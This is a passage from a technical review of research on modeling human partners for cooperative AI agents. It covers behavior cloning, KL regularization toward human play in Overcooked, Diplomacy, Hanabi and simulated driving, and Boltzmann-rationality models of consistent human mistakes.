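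Robots that learn from demonstrations have the same problem. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to copy a person using a robot arm to put a ball in a basket. The version with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in nearly all the failures the arm never left its resting position. The demonstrations began with idle moments, and when Cowling cut these from the training data, success in matched models rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70. The errors aren't fully comparable across policies, because some had to predict further ahead than others. For one of the policies, lower error did go with more success among the attempts in which the arm moved.

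This also casts doubt on the rule for when to stop training. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of robot chess, models trained on 100 simulated demonstrations reached their lowest held-out loss after about 2,000 updates, but at that point they never succeeded at the task. With further training, their success rate rose to 10% even though the loss more than doubled. Yang and colleagues stopped training each clone when its held-out loss first rose. That rule protects a clone that can already cook, but it may have stopped the plain clone's training before it learned to, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the expert start.

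Evidence from real players comes from a different game, Super Mario. *Stack more levels* (Arimura, Li and Togelius, 2026) first trained agents by reinforcement learning on up to 50,000 levels, then fine-tuned them with an added reward for acting like recorded people. The agents' most likely action matched the person's in 1.5% of recorded situations before fine-tuning and 32% afterwards. Agents trained to imitate from scratch reached 40% but did not become competent players. This supports learning the game before learning human habits. However, the fine-tuned agents kept earning the game's own reward, which also helps to preserve skill, so learning the game first may not fully explain their competence.

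### What the cooperator gains

A human model is useful here only if training with it produces a better teammate. Yang and colleagues used PPO to train a cooperator with each human model, using newly generated layouts throughout training, and then paired each cooperator with the simulated person on the five test layouts. Every cooperator started from the self-play agent's weights, so it could already cook when training began.

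The cooperators trained with the initialized clones scored highest on almost every layout, though sometimes by small margins. Self-play agents often forced the simulated person to change its path, while these cooperators tended to stay out of its way. On most test layouts, they also did at least as well as cooperators trained on the test layout itself with a clone that had seen recordings from it. Yang and colleagues suspect that training in varied kitchens helps PPO find a better policy.

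The cooperator trained with the plain clone scored lower than the self-play agent. Carroll and colleagues concluded in 2019 that even a flawed clone seems better than treating the person as optimal, but their clones could make soup. A cooperator whose partner never finishes a soup can only earn points by doing most of the work itself, which is poor preparation for a partner who is slow but competent. Yang and colleagues add that real players and self-play agents seem to differ much more in speed than in strategy. If so, an expert partner is a poor model of a person's pace but a roughly accurate model of their plan, while a bad clone is wrong about both.

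Yang and colleagues did not test any of these agents with real people, and the simulation favors their method. The same simulated person made the recordings and served as the test partner, so the cooperator was never tested with a new partner. That simulated person also makes a sensible move whenever it moves at all, so the assumption that people are closer to optimal than to random was built into the test. Early trials gave similar results with two other simulated people whose choices of job and route were noisier.

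It isn't obvious which simulated person is the most realistic. One that Yang and colleagues tuned to match people's scores waited only 4% of the time, and its loss on real human play was 3.19, worse than the 1.79 from giving all six actions equal probability. The version they used in the main experiments had a loss of 1.62 but scored further below real people. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), by other researchers, uses a simulated person from this work as its test partner on five unseen layouts, so its scores depend on the same choices.

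### Writing the human model by hand

Knott and colleagues had earlier tried to build a competent human model by writing rules for it. Their theory-of-mind model has a simple version of the ability to reason about what someone else is thinking. At each step, the model lists the jobs that need doing, such as putting an onion in a pot. It predicts which job its partner will do from what the partner is holding or could pick up nearby, and removes that job from the list. Then it chooses a job for itself and takes a step towards it.

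Adjustable settings make the model more or less like a person. The planning settings control how many jobs it looks ahead, whether it plans for both cooks or only for itself, and how often it reconsiders. The movement settings control how often it pauses, whether it stops to "think" after finishing a job, how readily it steps aside, and how often it takes a roundabout route. Knott and colleagues fitted the settings to recordings from four new layouts, with 28 to 31 games on each. The fitted models paused in about 60% of steps, close to the waiting rate in Yang and colleagues' work.

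Because the rules cover every state of the kitchen, the model doesn't fall apart in situations the recordings lack. Knott and colleagues put the fitted models and the best clones through the same tests as their agents:

| Human model | Odd kitchen states | Odd partners | Odd partners, memory needed | Average score with simulated partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
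| Theory-of-mind model | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

Training with the sturdier model mostly did not produce sturdier agents. An agent trained with one theory-of-mind model handled odd kitchen states better than an agent trained with one clone, but did the same or worse on everything else. That advantage disappeared once Knott and colleagues started the training games from states in human recordings. The rule-based theory-of-mind model had apparently helped mainly by leading the agent into unfamiliar states.

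Adding theory-of-mind models did not help the way adding clones did. An agent trained with twenty of them usually performed only as well as, or worse than, an agent trained with one. Knott and colleagues suggest that these hand-built models differed too much for the agent to learn to work with all of them. This is plausible, since the quality of an agent trained with just one model depended a lot on which model it was. But results improved slowly as the group grew to 500, which doesn't fit well with that explanation. Choosing the models' settings at random also worked better on average than choosing them by hand for variety, although it was clearly worse on some measures on one layout, Bottleneck.

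A mixed group of ten clones and ten theory-of-mind models gave the highest average score, but it had an advantage because the simulated partners used for scoring were also half clones and half theory-of-mind models. Its gain over twenty clones came entirely from Bottleneck, where the cooks share a corridor that only one of them can use at a time. On the tests of odd situations, the mixed group did about as well as the clones alone. The hand-built theory-of-mind models therefore added some robustness to odd states, though varying the starting states did this just as well. They may also have added some ordinary skill on one layout.

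*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) gives clones some structure without hand-written rules. It has a vision-language model describe recorded behavior in words, then trains a network to generate a compact version of such descriptions from the game's recent history. The clone chooses its actions based on the current state and this "inner speech", so it can keep to one style for a while, which a clone without memory struggles to do. In Overcooked, these clones scored higher with human proxies than clones trained in other ways, but the comparison did not include real human partners.

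The expert start and the hand-built model could also be combined by starting the clone from a theory of how people play instead of from optimal play. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, did this for choices between gambles. They used a psychological model with biases, such as expecting the worst outcome, to generate answers to about 100,000 made-up problems. They trained a network to copy those answers, then adjusted it gently on human choices from a set of only 90 problems, holding out a third for testing. The network predicted people's choices better than any earlier method. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Knott and colleagues tried the equivalent in Overcooked, which would be to train a network on games played by theory-of-mind models and then fine-tune it on recordings.

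## Keeping reinforcement learning close to human play

Yang and colleagues started from a skilled agent and used recordings to make it more human. Other researchers do the reverse, cloning human players and then using reinforcement learning or search to make the clone stronger. Human habits tend to fade as the policy improves. Human regularization counters this by penalizing the agent for acting unlike the original clone, which serves as its anchor policy. This penalty remains unless researchers reduce it, even after long training has weakened the influence of the starting weights.

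### The price of an unusual move

For a single decision, let $Q(a)$ be the reward the agent expects after action $a$. Let $\pi(a)$ and $\pi_{\text{anc}}(a)$ be the probabilities that the agent and the anchor give to that action. The agent maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{anc}}(a)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence of the agent from the anchor. It is zero when the two policies match and large when the agent favors actions that the anchor rarely takes. The number $\lambda$ sets the price. The policy that maximizes this expression is

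$$P(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{anc}}(a)\,\exp\!\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big).$$

Suppose people make their usual move 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time, and that the usual move is worth 1.0 points and the alternative 1.5. At $\lambda = 1$, the two weights are $0.9\,e^{1} \approx 2.45$ and $0.1\,e^{1.5} \approx 0.45$, so the agent still makes the usual move about 85% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it makes the usual move only about 6% of the time. The two moves are equally likely at $\lambda \approx 0.23$. In general, an action that people take $k$ times less often has to be worth $\lambda \ln k$ more points before the agent takes it equally often.

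When two actions have the same value, the exponentials cancel and the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as the anchor. This makes the rule well suited to conventions. In Coordination Ring, going clockwise may earn the same reward as going anticlockwise, so even a small $\lambda$ makes the agent follow the direction people prefer.

If the anchor picks every action equally often, the rule gives the noisy partners that Mahlau and colleagues used to train Albatross, with their $\tau$ equal to $1/\lambda$. A human anchor adds information about which minor mistakes people make and which arbitrary habits they have.

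### Search that is stronger and still human

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applied this idea to programs that look ahead before they move. They first tested chess and Go with Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that explores promising continuations and implicitly favors moves close to a given policy. For chess, that policy was a network trained on about 10 million games by players of similar strength. The network for players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of their moves, and adding a well-tuned search raised this to 54.3%. In Go, search raised accuracy on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%. Some settings that improved prediction also won more than 85% of games against the same network without search.

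Making a clone stronger also makes it play more like a human, probably because good players look ahead and a clone that picks moves without looking ahead misses part of what they do. In chess, the gain in similarity to human play was larger for stronger players, which fits this explanation.

Jacob and colleagues then turned to Diplomacy, a seven-player board game about controlling Europe, in which players move simultaneously and usually need each other's support to advance. They used the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk, and built a new search method for it, piKL, which explicitly includes the KL penalty. At $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much against six clones. At $\lambda = 0.001$, even this small penalty made piKL better than search without it, by about 5% in score against the clones and 6% in prediction accuracy.

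### Separate prices for the partner and the cooperator

A cooperative agent should expect its partner to play like a person, but it doesn't have to make a person's mistakes itself. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) therefore used different values of $\lambda$ for the simulated players and for the agent's own moves.

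Regularizing the simulated partner gives the agent a better model of people. A plain clone makes more mistakes than the people it copies, so an agent trained with it adapts to a partner less capable than a real person. Improving the clone through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for deviating from its original behavior, removes its worst mistakes while preserving most of its human conventions. Without the penalty, the partner would drift toward self-play conventions that people don't share.

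Regularizing the cooperator discourages it from exploiting flaws in that model. In the earlier example, where standing in an unusual corner makes the clone hurry, a regularized agent goes there only if the apparent gain is larger than the penalty. The penalty also keeps the game closer to situations that the recordings cover.

Bakhtin and colleagues built these ideas into an agent called Diplodocus. During self-play, each simulated player draws its $\lambda$ at random, so the agent meets some players who stick to human habits and others who mostly pursue points. They trained two versions with different ranges of $\lambda$. When choosing moves in a real game, the agent uses $\lambda = 0.0001$, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 to make its openings more varied and human-like.

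The agents played in a mixed population of programs and in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each tournament game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. With seven players per game, an average player would score 14.3%.

| Agent | $\lambda$ of other players in training | Agent's own $\lambda$ | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
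| DORA, self-play from scratch | no anchor | no anchor | 13% | 13% |
| BRBot, best response to the clone | so high that they play like the clone | 0 | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 0.0001 or 0.1 | 0.0001 | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | 0.01 or 0.1 | 0.0001 | 28% | 27% |

Diplodocus clearly beat BRBot in games among programs, but in the tournament with people the gap was only three or four percentage points. Each average had a standard error of four points, so the tournament alone does not show that regularization helped. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and each also named a version of it as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

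The comparison changes both the partners and the agent's own penalty for departing from human play, so it cannot separate their effects. But a penalty weight of 0.0001 is tiny when a whole game is worth at most 1. With that weight, a move that people make 100 times less often than another needs to gain only about 0.0005 more to be equally likely. The better model of the other players therefore probably explains most of the difference.

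Another agent in the study, DNVI, started self-play from networks trained on human games but had no penalty. That start was not enough to keep it close to human play, and its predictions of human moves got worse as training continued. It scored 15% among programs.

### Three uses of the anchor in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They use a limited supply of hints to help each other play five colors of cards in ascending order. A perfect score is 25, and a team that makes three invalid plays gets zero. Conventions matter a lot because a hint can mean "play this card" or "don't throw this card away", depending on what the players expect of each other.

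Jacob and colleagues tried their method on Hanabi with a clone trained on about 236,000 games from the website BoardGameArena. In the version below, both players search, and each always takes the action with the highest weight:

| Policy | Human moves predicted | Average score with its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Search without an anchor ($\lambda = 0$) | 25.3% | 19.98 |
| Search with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 56.0% | 23.72 |
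| Search with $\lambda = 1$ | 60.2% | 23.39 |
| Search with $\lambda = 2$ | 62.4% | 22.93 |
| Clone, no search | 63.6% | 19.72 |

Search without an anchor is the least human policy in the table and barely outscores the clone. The gain is small because each player plans as if its partner will act like the clone. That assumption holds when only one player searches, and the score is 22.78. When both search, both depart from the clone, and the score drops to 19.98. With $\lambda = 0.5$, both stay close to the clone, so the score rises from 23.07 when one player searches to 23.72 when both do.

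Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned this into piKL3, a full method for training a cooperator, in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. It uses regularization to build the human model, train a best response to it, and correct that response during play.

The human model has to cover a range of skill levels. Hu and colleagues started with the same kind of clone, which scores 19.72 when paired with a copy of itself. They had it play 250,000 games using regularized search, drawing each player's $\lambda$ from ranges centered on 1, 2, 5 or 10. A high $\lambda$ produces an average player, and a low one produces a strong player with recognizably human habits. They then trained a new network to imitate these games, with the center of the range as an extra input so that it can play at all four levels. It scores from 21.81 at $\lambda = 10$ to 22.66 at $\lambda = 1$. Generating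 the games took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors.

The cooperator learns a best response to this model by Q-learning, which estimates the total reward $Q(h,a)$ that follows from taking action $a$ after history $h$. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent's next action will be the one with the highest estimate. Hu and colleagues change that assumption:

$$Q(h_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma\, Q(h_{t+1},a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a \big[\,Q(h_{t+1},a) + \lambda \log \pi_{BC}(a \mid h_{t+1})\,\big].$$

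Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is a factor that slightly discounts later rewards, and $\pi_{BC}$ is the original clone. The human term influences which action the agent takes next but is not part of the reward, so $Q$ still estimates points in the game for an agent that will keep playing in a fairly human way.

At this stage $\lambda$ is only 0.1. If the clone gives one action 60% and another 1%, the agent takes the rarer one only if it expects to gain more than $0.1 \times \ln 60 \approx 0.41$ points. So when two actions are nearly equal in expected value, the agent mostly does what people do, but it can still avoid a person's serious mistakes.

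During a real game, the cooperator also searches before each move. A person may create a situation that never came up in training, where the network's choice could be disastrous, and simulating a few moves ahead is often enough to reveal this. The search uses the trained cooperator as its anchor, not the clone, and $\lambda$ is 2, so it changes the cooperator's choice mainly when an alternative looks much better.

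### Hanabi with real people

Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with a plain best response to the clone. They recruited 56 testers of varying skill through social media, Reddit and Hanabi communities. Each tester played with both agents and with a human expert, in random order and without knowing which partner was which. The agents waited before some moves so that their speed would not reveal that they were AI.

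| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Both agents had higher averages than the human experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours but were used to partners who shared their conventions. The difference between the two agents was not significant. piKL3 scored about 25 points more in total over all 56 testers, but 20 of those points came from the two newcomers. The plain best response did slightly better with beginners and intermediate players, who made up most of the group.

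Hu and colleagues expected piKL3's lead with experts because its model includes stronger players, so they ran another experiment with experts only. Each expert alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and earned $0.60 per point. piKL3 averaged 22.23 points over 113 games, with perfect scores in 31.9% of them. The plain best response averaged 21.21 over 111 games, with perfect scores in 22.5%.

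Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games. Their standard errors imply that these are one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11. The experts also knew which agent they were playing with, and several games by the same person are not independent evidence. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that regularization improved play with people. Hu and colleagues were also unable to test the three parts of the method separately, so it isn't clear which part would be responsible for any improvement.

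They say the method's main limitation is that it needs a large human dataset. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, address this by asking researchers to train Hanabi agents with only 3,079 recorded games. The agents are tested with human proxies built from a far larger set of 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues trained clones on these games, then improved them by self-play with a KL penalty for departing from the clone's behavior. This use of partner regularization for testing is meant to make the proxies more reliable in unfamiliar states. The proxies also use the history of the game, so they can respond when a partner does something unexpected.

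### Driving with half an hour of recordings

Much smaller datasets have been enough in simulated traffic. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, added a human anchor to PPO and trained a policy that controls every car in the scene. They trained the anchor on 200 nine-second scenes from Waymo's public driving dataset, 30 minutes in total. Through self-play alone, cars can learn to weave through gaps that would alarm a person, because every other car has learned the same habits. A car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and nothing else, so any courteous driving has to come from the anchor.

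The policy minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{anc}} \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary PPO loss. The anchor now comes first in the KL divergence, which changes what the agent pays for. Suppose people turn left half the time and right half the time, and the agent always turns left. With the agent first, the divergence is only $\ln 2$, because everything the agent does is something people do. With the anchor first, it is infinite, because the agent never does something that people often do. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form of the penalty critical in their own games.

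Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes. In some tests one policy drove every car, and in others it drove a single car among replays of recorded traffic. The best setting was $\lambda = 0.06$:

| Policy | Reached destination, with own copies | Reached destination, with replayed drivers | Collided with another car, with replayed drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 49% | 44% | 14% |
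| Self-play PPO | 86% | 67% | 27% |
| Self-play PPO with anchor | 87% | 76% | 15% |

The anchor nearly halved collisions with replayed drivers without visibly worsening results in self-play. On the training scenes, the regularized cars stayed 60% closer to the paths of the recorded drivers, and the share that reached their destination fell by about one percentage point. The drawbacks look larger in a check with ten training runs of each method on 50 scenes, where the anchor lowered the share that reached their destination from 93.6% to 91.1% and raised collisions in self-play from 3.3% to 5.0%.

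The anchor drove poorly, as the table shows, but the trained policy avoided many of its mistakes. The penalty for disagreeing with the anchor is designed to allow this, because a car loses a whole point for leaving the road, which outweighs a moderate penalty. The policy still picked up some of the anchor's flaws, and cars left the road more often as Cornelisse and Vinitsky increased $\lambda$.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a much faster simulator and varied the amount of human data. Each policy trained for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving. Without an anchor, the car caused a collision with replayed traffic in 2.1% of scenes. An anchor trained on 10 minutes of driving reduced this to 1.4%, and one trained on 30 minutes reduced it to 0.7%. Beyond that, more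 data made little difference, with collision rates of 0.6% for 3 hours and 0.8% for 30 hours.

However, the 10-minute anchor raised the overall collision rate, including collisions the car did not cause, from 2.7% to 3.9%. Every anchor also made the car leave the road somewhat more often. The recordings also supplied the roads, starting positions and destinations for self-play, so the simulations contained more information about human driving than the anchor's 30 minutes.

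Neither study included live drivers. A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the agent does, so these tests measure whether the agent fits in with what people did but not how people would respond to it.

### A language model as the anchor

In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) took the anchor from a language model instead of recordings, by asking the model which actions would follow a written instruction. They first tried this in a small game where only Alice can see which of five balls are worth a point. Alice says a number, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. Many codes work equally well, and ordinary Q-learning settles on an arbitrary one. When Bob's anchor followed the instruction to select the same number as his partner, all ten training runs found the natural code, in which Bob takes the ball Alice names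 and ends the game when she repeats herself.

The instruction does not cover when to stop. Bob learned that from the game's reward, while the language model only influenced the choice between equally good codes.

Hu and Sadigh wrote two instructions for Hanabi, one to treat color hints as a signal to play a card and one to treat rank hints that way. For each version of the agent, they gave GPT-3.5 one instruction and a description of the partner's last action, then asked whether the agent should take each possible action. They used the yes-or-no answers as the anchor and trained the agent with the same modified Q-learning target as in piKL3. Both versions scored about as well in self-play as an agent without an anchor, but each used hints as its instruction described.

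Ten people then played with the agents. They averaged 18.70 with a regularized agent when they had read its instruction, 7.80 with one whose instruction they had not seen, and 9.80 with the agent trained without an anchor. In this small test, the anchor alone therefore had no measurable effect on cooperation. It helped by making the agent follow a convention that someone could explain in a sentence. This is useful when people can read instructions before they start, but it doesn't solve the problem of playing well with a stranger who has not been told anything.

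### What an anchor would need in Overcooked

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of a human KL penalty in Overcooked, though the amount of data does not rule one out. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* uses 70% of the 2019 recordings for training, which gives 9 to 14 games per layout, each about 1,200 steps long. With two players per game, that is roughly 22,000 to 34,000 actions per layout, compared with about 18,000 for the 2024 driving anchor. The Hanabi anchor, however, used well over 200,000 whole games, and in Overcooked, as in Hanabi, a good move often depends on what the partner intends.

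The choice of $\lambda$ would matter because a large share of the recorded actions are "do nothing". Suppose the anchor assigns a probability of 58% to standing still and 20% to the most useful move. A pair that serves ten soups in 400 steps earns 0.5 points per step, so the team loses about that much with each wasted step. At $\lambda = 1$, the agent would stand still nearly twice as often as it made the useful move. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it would make the useful move about 50 times as often as it stood still, but would still follow the anchor when two routes were equally quick. A small $\lambda$ therefore looks right for the cooperator. Its simulated partner should keep more of the pauses, since real partners will pause.

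A small dataset also makes the anchor's low probabilities less reliable. If a sensible move is missing from a dozen games, the clone may give it a probability of 0.0001, which the logarithm turns into a penalty of $9.2\lambda$. Mixing a little random play into the clone would limit this penalty. If 5% of the anchor's choices were uniformly random, every action would have a probability of at least 0.8%, and the penalty would be at most about $4.8\lambda$.

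Mixing in random play would not help in kitchen states missing from the recordings, such as counters full of plates. The clone's most likely action can be wrong in those states, and the penalty would pull the agent toward it. An anchor that started from Yang and colleagues' expert might be safer, because it would at least be able to cook there.

The agent can also learn only the clone's habits from the penalty for departing from the clone. Yu and colleagues found that cloned cooks miss part of the range of human play, so a strong penalty would pull the agent toward a narrower style than real people have. If half the recorded pairs in Coordination Ring went clockwise and half anticlockwise, a clone without memory might give both directions similar probabilities. The penalty would then favor neither direction, and the agent would still have to work out from its partner's movements which way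 that person is going.

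## Predicting consistent human mistakes without recordings

A cook who has gone clockwise around Coordination Ring on the last three trips will probably do so again, even if the other way is shorter. This is an example of systematic suboptimality, a consistent departure from the best play. A partner could plan around the habit after seeing it a few times. But the most common model of human error treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones, so it repeats the same wrong prediction on every trip.

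### Boltzmann rationality

Boltzmann rationality assumes that people usually choose well and that the more a mistake costs, the less often they make it. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. If a trajectory $\xi$ earns a total reward of $R(\xi)$, the model gives it the probability

$$P(\xi) \propto e^{\beta R(\xi)}.$$

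For a single decision, this is the rule that Mahlau and colleagues used for Albatross's noisy partners, with $\beta$ in place of their $\tau$. A higher $\beta$ again means play closer to perfect. The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

To see why past actions don't affect the prediction, split the total reward into what the person has already earned and what is still to come:

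$$e^{\beta R(\xi)} = e^{\beta R_{\text{past}}}\, e^{\beta R_{\text{future}}}.$$

The first factor is the same for every way of continuing the game from the current state, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The probabilities then depend only on the current state and the future rewards.

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate the problem with a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. Boltzmann rationality still predicts that B is the most likely choice on day five, with the same probabilities as on day one. Economists have the same difficulty with the logit model, which uses the same formula. EPFL's *Discrete Panel Data* points out that the basic version treats one person's repeated choices as independent, although the personal factors behind them persist.

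Adjusting $\beta$ doesn't solve this. A program can detect a clumsy partner by estimating $\beta$ during a game, as Albatross does, but route B remains the most likely choice at any $\beta$ above zero, so no value predicts that the commuter will take A again. The amount of noise is also limited in practice. Laidlaw and Dragan set $1/\beta$ to 0.1 in Overcooked because at higher values the simulated cooks earned almost nothing.

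*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a similar limit in experiments that inferred simulated people's goals from their choices. Fitting $\beta$ to each kind of person improved the inferences for short-sighted people, but not for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets $\beta$ vary with the state. This allows for people who make more errors in some situations than in others, but the best route is still the most likely one.

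Another option is to model the cause of the mistakes. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) assumes that people plan well but stop early, and estimates how far ahead each person looks. Someone who looks only two steps ahead in a maze will miss the same distant exit every time. In a test with simulated maze-walkers, this model predicted 44% of moves correctly, and a Boltzmann model predicted 20%. The test favored the first model because the walkers really were planners with limited foresight. With human data, including chess games, it matched or beat Boltzmann models.

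### Probabilities for whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan's solution doesn't require knowing the cause. They assume that a person chooses a policy, which amounts to a complete set of habits, and then sticks to it. The Boltzmann policy distribution gives each policy $\pi$ the probability

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward from following it. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person who has a slightly bad policy will make the same mistakes again and again. Each action the person takes is therefore evidence about the next. Policies that made the observed actions likely gain probability, by Bayes' rule, and the prediction is an average over all policies with these updated weights.

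The formula also includes a starting weight for each policy that doesn't depend on reward. Laidlaw and Dragan set these weights with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, with a parameter $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is small, most policies nearly always take the same action in a given state, and when it is large, most spread their choices evenly across actions.

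The commuter's policy is just three probabilities, one per route, so the update is easy to work out. If we ignore reward for the moment, the predicted probability of route A after $n$ days, $n_A$ of them on route A, is

$$\frac{\alpha + n_A}{3\alpha + n}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, this starts at $0.2/0.6 = 1/3$. It rises to 0.75 after one day on route A and to $4.2/4.6 \approx 0.91$ after four. With $\alpha = 1$, four days would raise it only to 0.71, because a less consistent person's past choices are weaker evidence of the next one.

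Now bring back the reward. Suppose that A and C are equally long, and let $k$ be $\beta$ times the extra reward from always taking B instead of never taking it. A policy that takes B with probability $p_B$ has its weight multiplied by $e^{k p_B}$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the predictions are:

| Strength of the reward term | Day 1: route A | Day 1: route B | Day 5, after four days on A: route A | Day 5, after four days on A: route B |
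|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 0$ (reward ignored) | 33% | 33% | 91% | 4% |
| $k = 2$ | 18% | 64% | 89% | 6% |
| $k = 10$ | 2% | 96% | 55% | 42% |

When the detour carries a small penalty, four days of evidence almost completely outweigh the initial preference for B. When the penalty is large, the model still switches its main prediction to A, but with much less confidence. The reward term matters most when there is little evidence, which is also when a cooperator most needs a sensible guess about its partner.

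The two parameters separate properties that Boltzmann rationality combines. Here, $\beta$ determines how much a person's habits are likely to reduce their reward, and $\alpha$ determines how consistently the person follows those habits.

### Approximating the distribution in a kitchen

A policy for Overcooked gives a probability for each of six actions in every kitchen state, and there are so many states that no one could list the policies and add up their weights. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network that takes the state $s$ and a latent variable $z$ and outputs the probability of each action. The latent variable is a list of 1,000 random numbers that stays the same throughout a game. Each $z$ selects one policy, so drawing a new $z$ is like drawing a new person.

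The network must produce policies in the right proportions. Getting as close as possible to the true distribution, as measured by KL divergence, turns out to mean maximizing

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}[J(\pi)] + \mathcal{H},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the distribution over policies. The first term rewards good play and the second rewards variety among the policies. Without the second term, the network could ignore $z$ and play the same excellent policy every time, which would just be self-play.

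PPO can handle the first term, but nobody knows how to compute the entropy of a distribution over such complicated objects directly. Laidlaw and Dragan use the fact that, apart from a constant, this entropy is minus the KL divergence from the starting distribution. They estimate that divergence with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the two sources of policies apart. It looks at ten steps of play and gives a score $d$, which is high if the policy seems to come from the first network and low if it seems to come from the starting distribution. For a perfectly trained discriminator, the average score of the first network's policies equals the KL divergence. The first network can therefore maximize

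$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\beta J(\pi_z) - d(\pi_z)\big].$$

The two networks train against each other, as in some image generators, and Laidlaw and Dragan found that this training tended to be unstable. In each round, they drew 250 values of $z$ and collected 100,000 steps of play.

To predict a particular person's next action, the program has to work out which values of $z$ fit what that person has done so far. Laidlaw and Dragan tried estimating a range for each of the 1,000 numbers, but this was slow and could not represent cases where two quite different styles both fit. Their better method skips this estimation. They drew 50,000 policies, had each play one game, and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict each action from everything that came before it. The best predictor for these games averages over all the policies that could have produced the play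 so far, weighted by how well they fit, so training pushes the transformer toward this Bayesian answer without computing it explicitly.

None of this training used human recordings. It needed only a simulator and the rules for scoring.

Unlike the commuter, who faces the same choice every morning, a cook seldom sees exactly the same kitchen twice, so predicting the cook's next action usually means relying on actions taken in other states. The starting distribution treats each state separately, so on its own it provides no way to do this. Part of the connection between states comes from the reward, since some habits only work well together. The rest probably comes from the network, which tends to give similar outputs for similar states.

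### How well it predicts people

The first test was a small grid in which simulated people walked back and forth around an obstacle to collect apples. Some always went around it the same way, while others chose at random each time. The policy distribution predicted all of them better than Boltzmann rationality did, with the largest advantage for the most consistent walkers. It had an advantage even for those who chose at random because it quickly learned that they never turned back halfway.

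Laidlaw and Dragan then tested how well each model predicted a player's next action from the game so far. They used the 2019 recordings of pairs of people playing Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. The clone had trained on half of these recordings, and they tested all the models on the other half.

| Human model | Human recordings used in training | Prediction of real players, all three layouts |
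|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | none | no better than chance |
| Boltzmann rationality | none | no better than chance |
| Policy distribution with transformer | none | nearly as good as the clone |
| Clone | half of the recordings | best or close to it |

The policy distribution did this with less than three minutes of play from the person it was predicting. In Overcooked, Laidlaw and Dragan's method saves only about 25 minutes of recording per layout and requires a good deal of extra computation, though they describe the clone as needing vast amounts of data. The saving would matter more in tasks where recordings are hard to get.

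As in the experiments on building human models from few recordings, waiting complicates the comparison, because a model can score well just by predicting "stay". Laidlaw and Dragan showed this with a version that used no information about the reward. It started from completely random policies and updated on the person's actions in the same way. It seemed to rival both the clone and the full policy distribution, but mostly because it kept predicting "stay".

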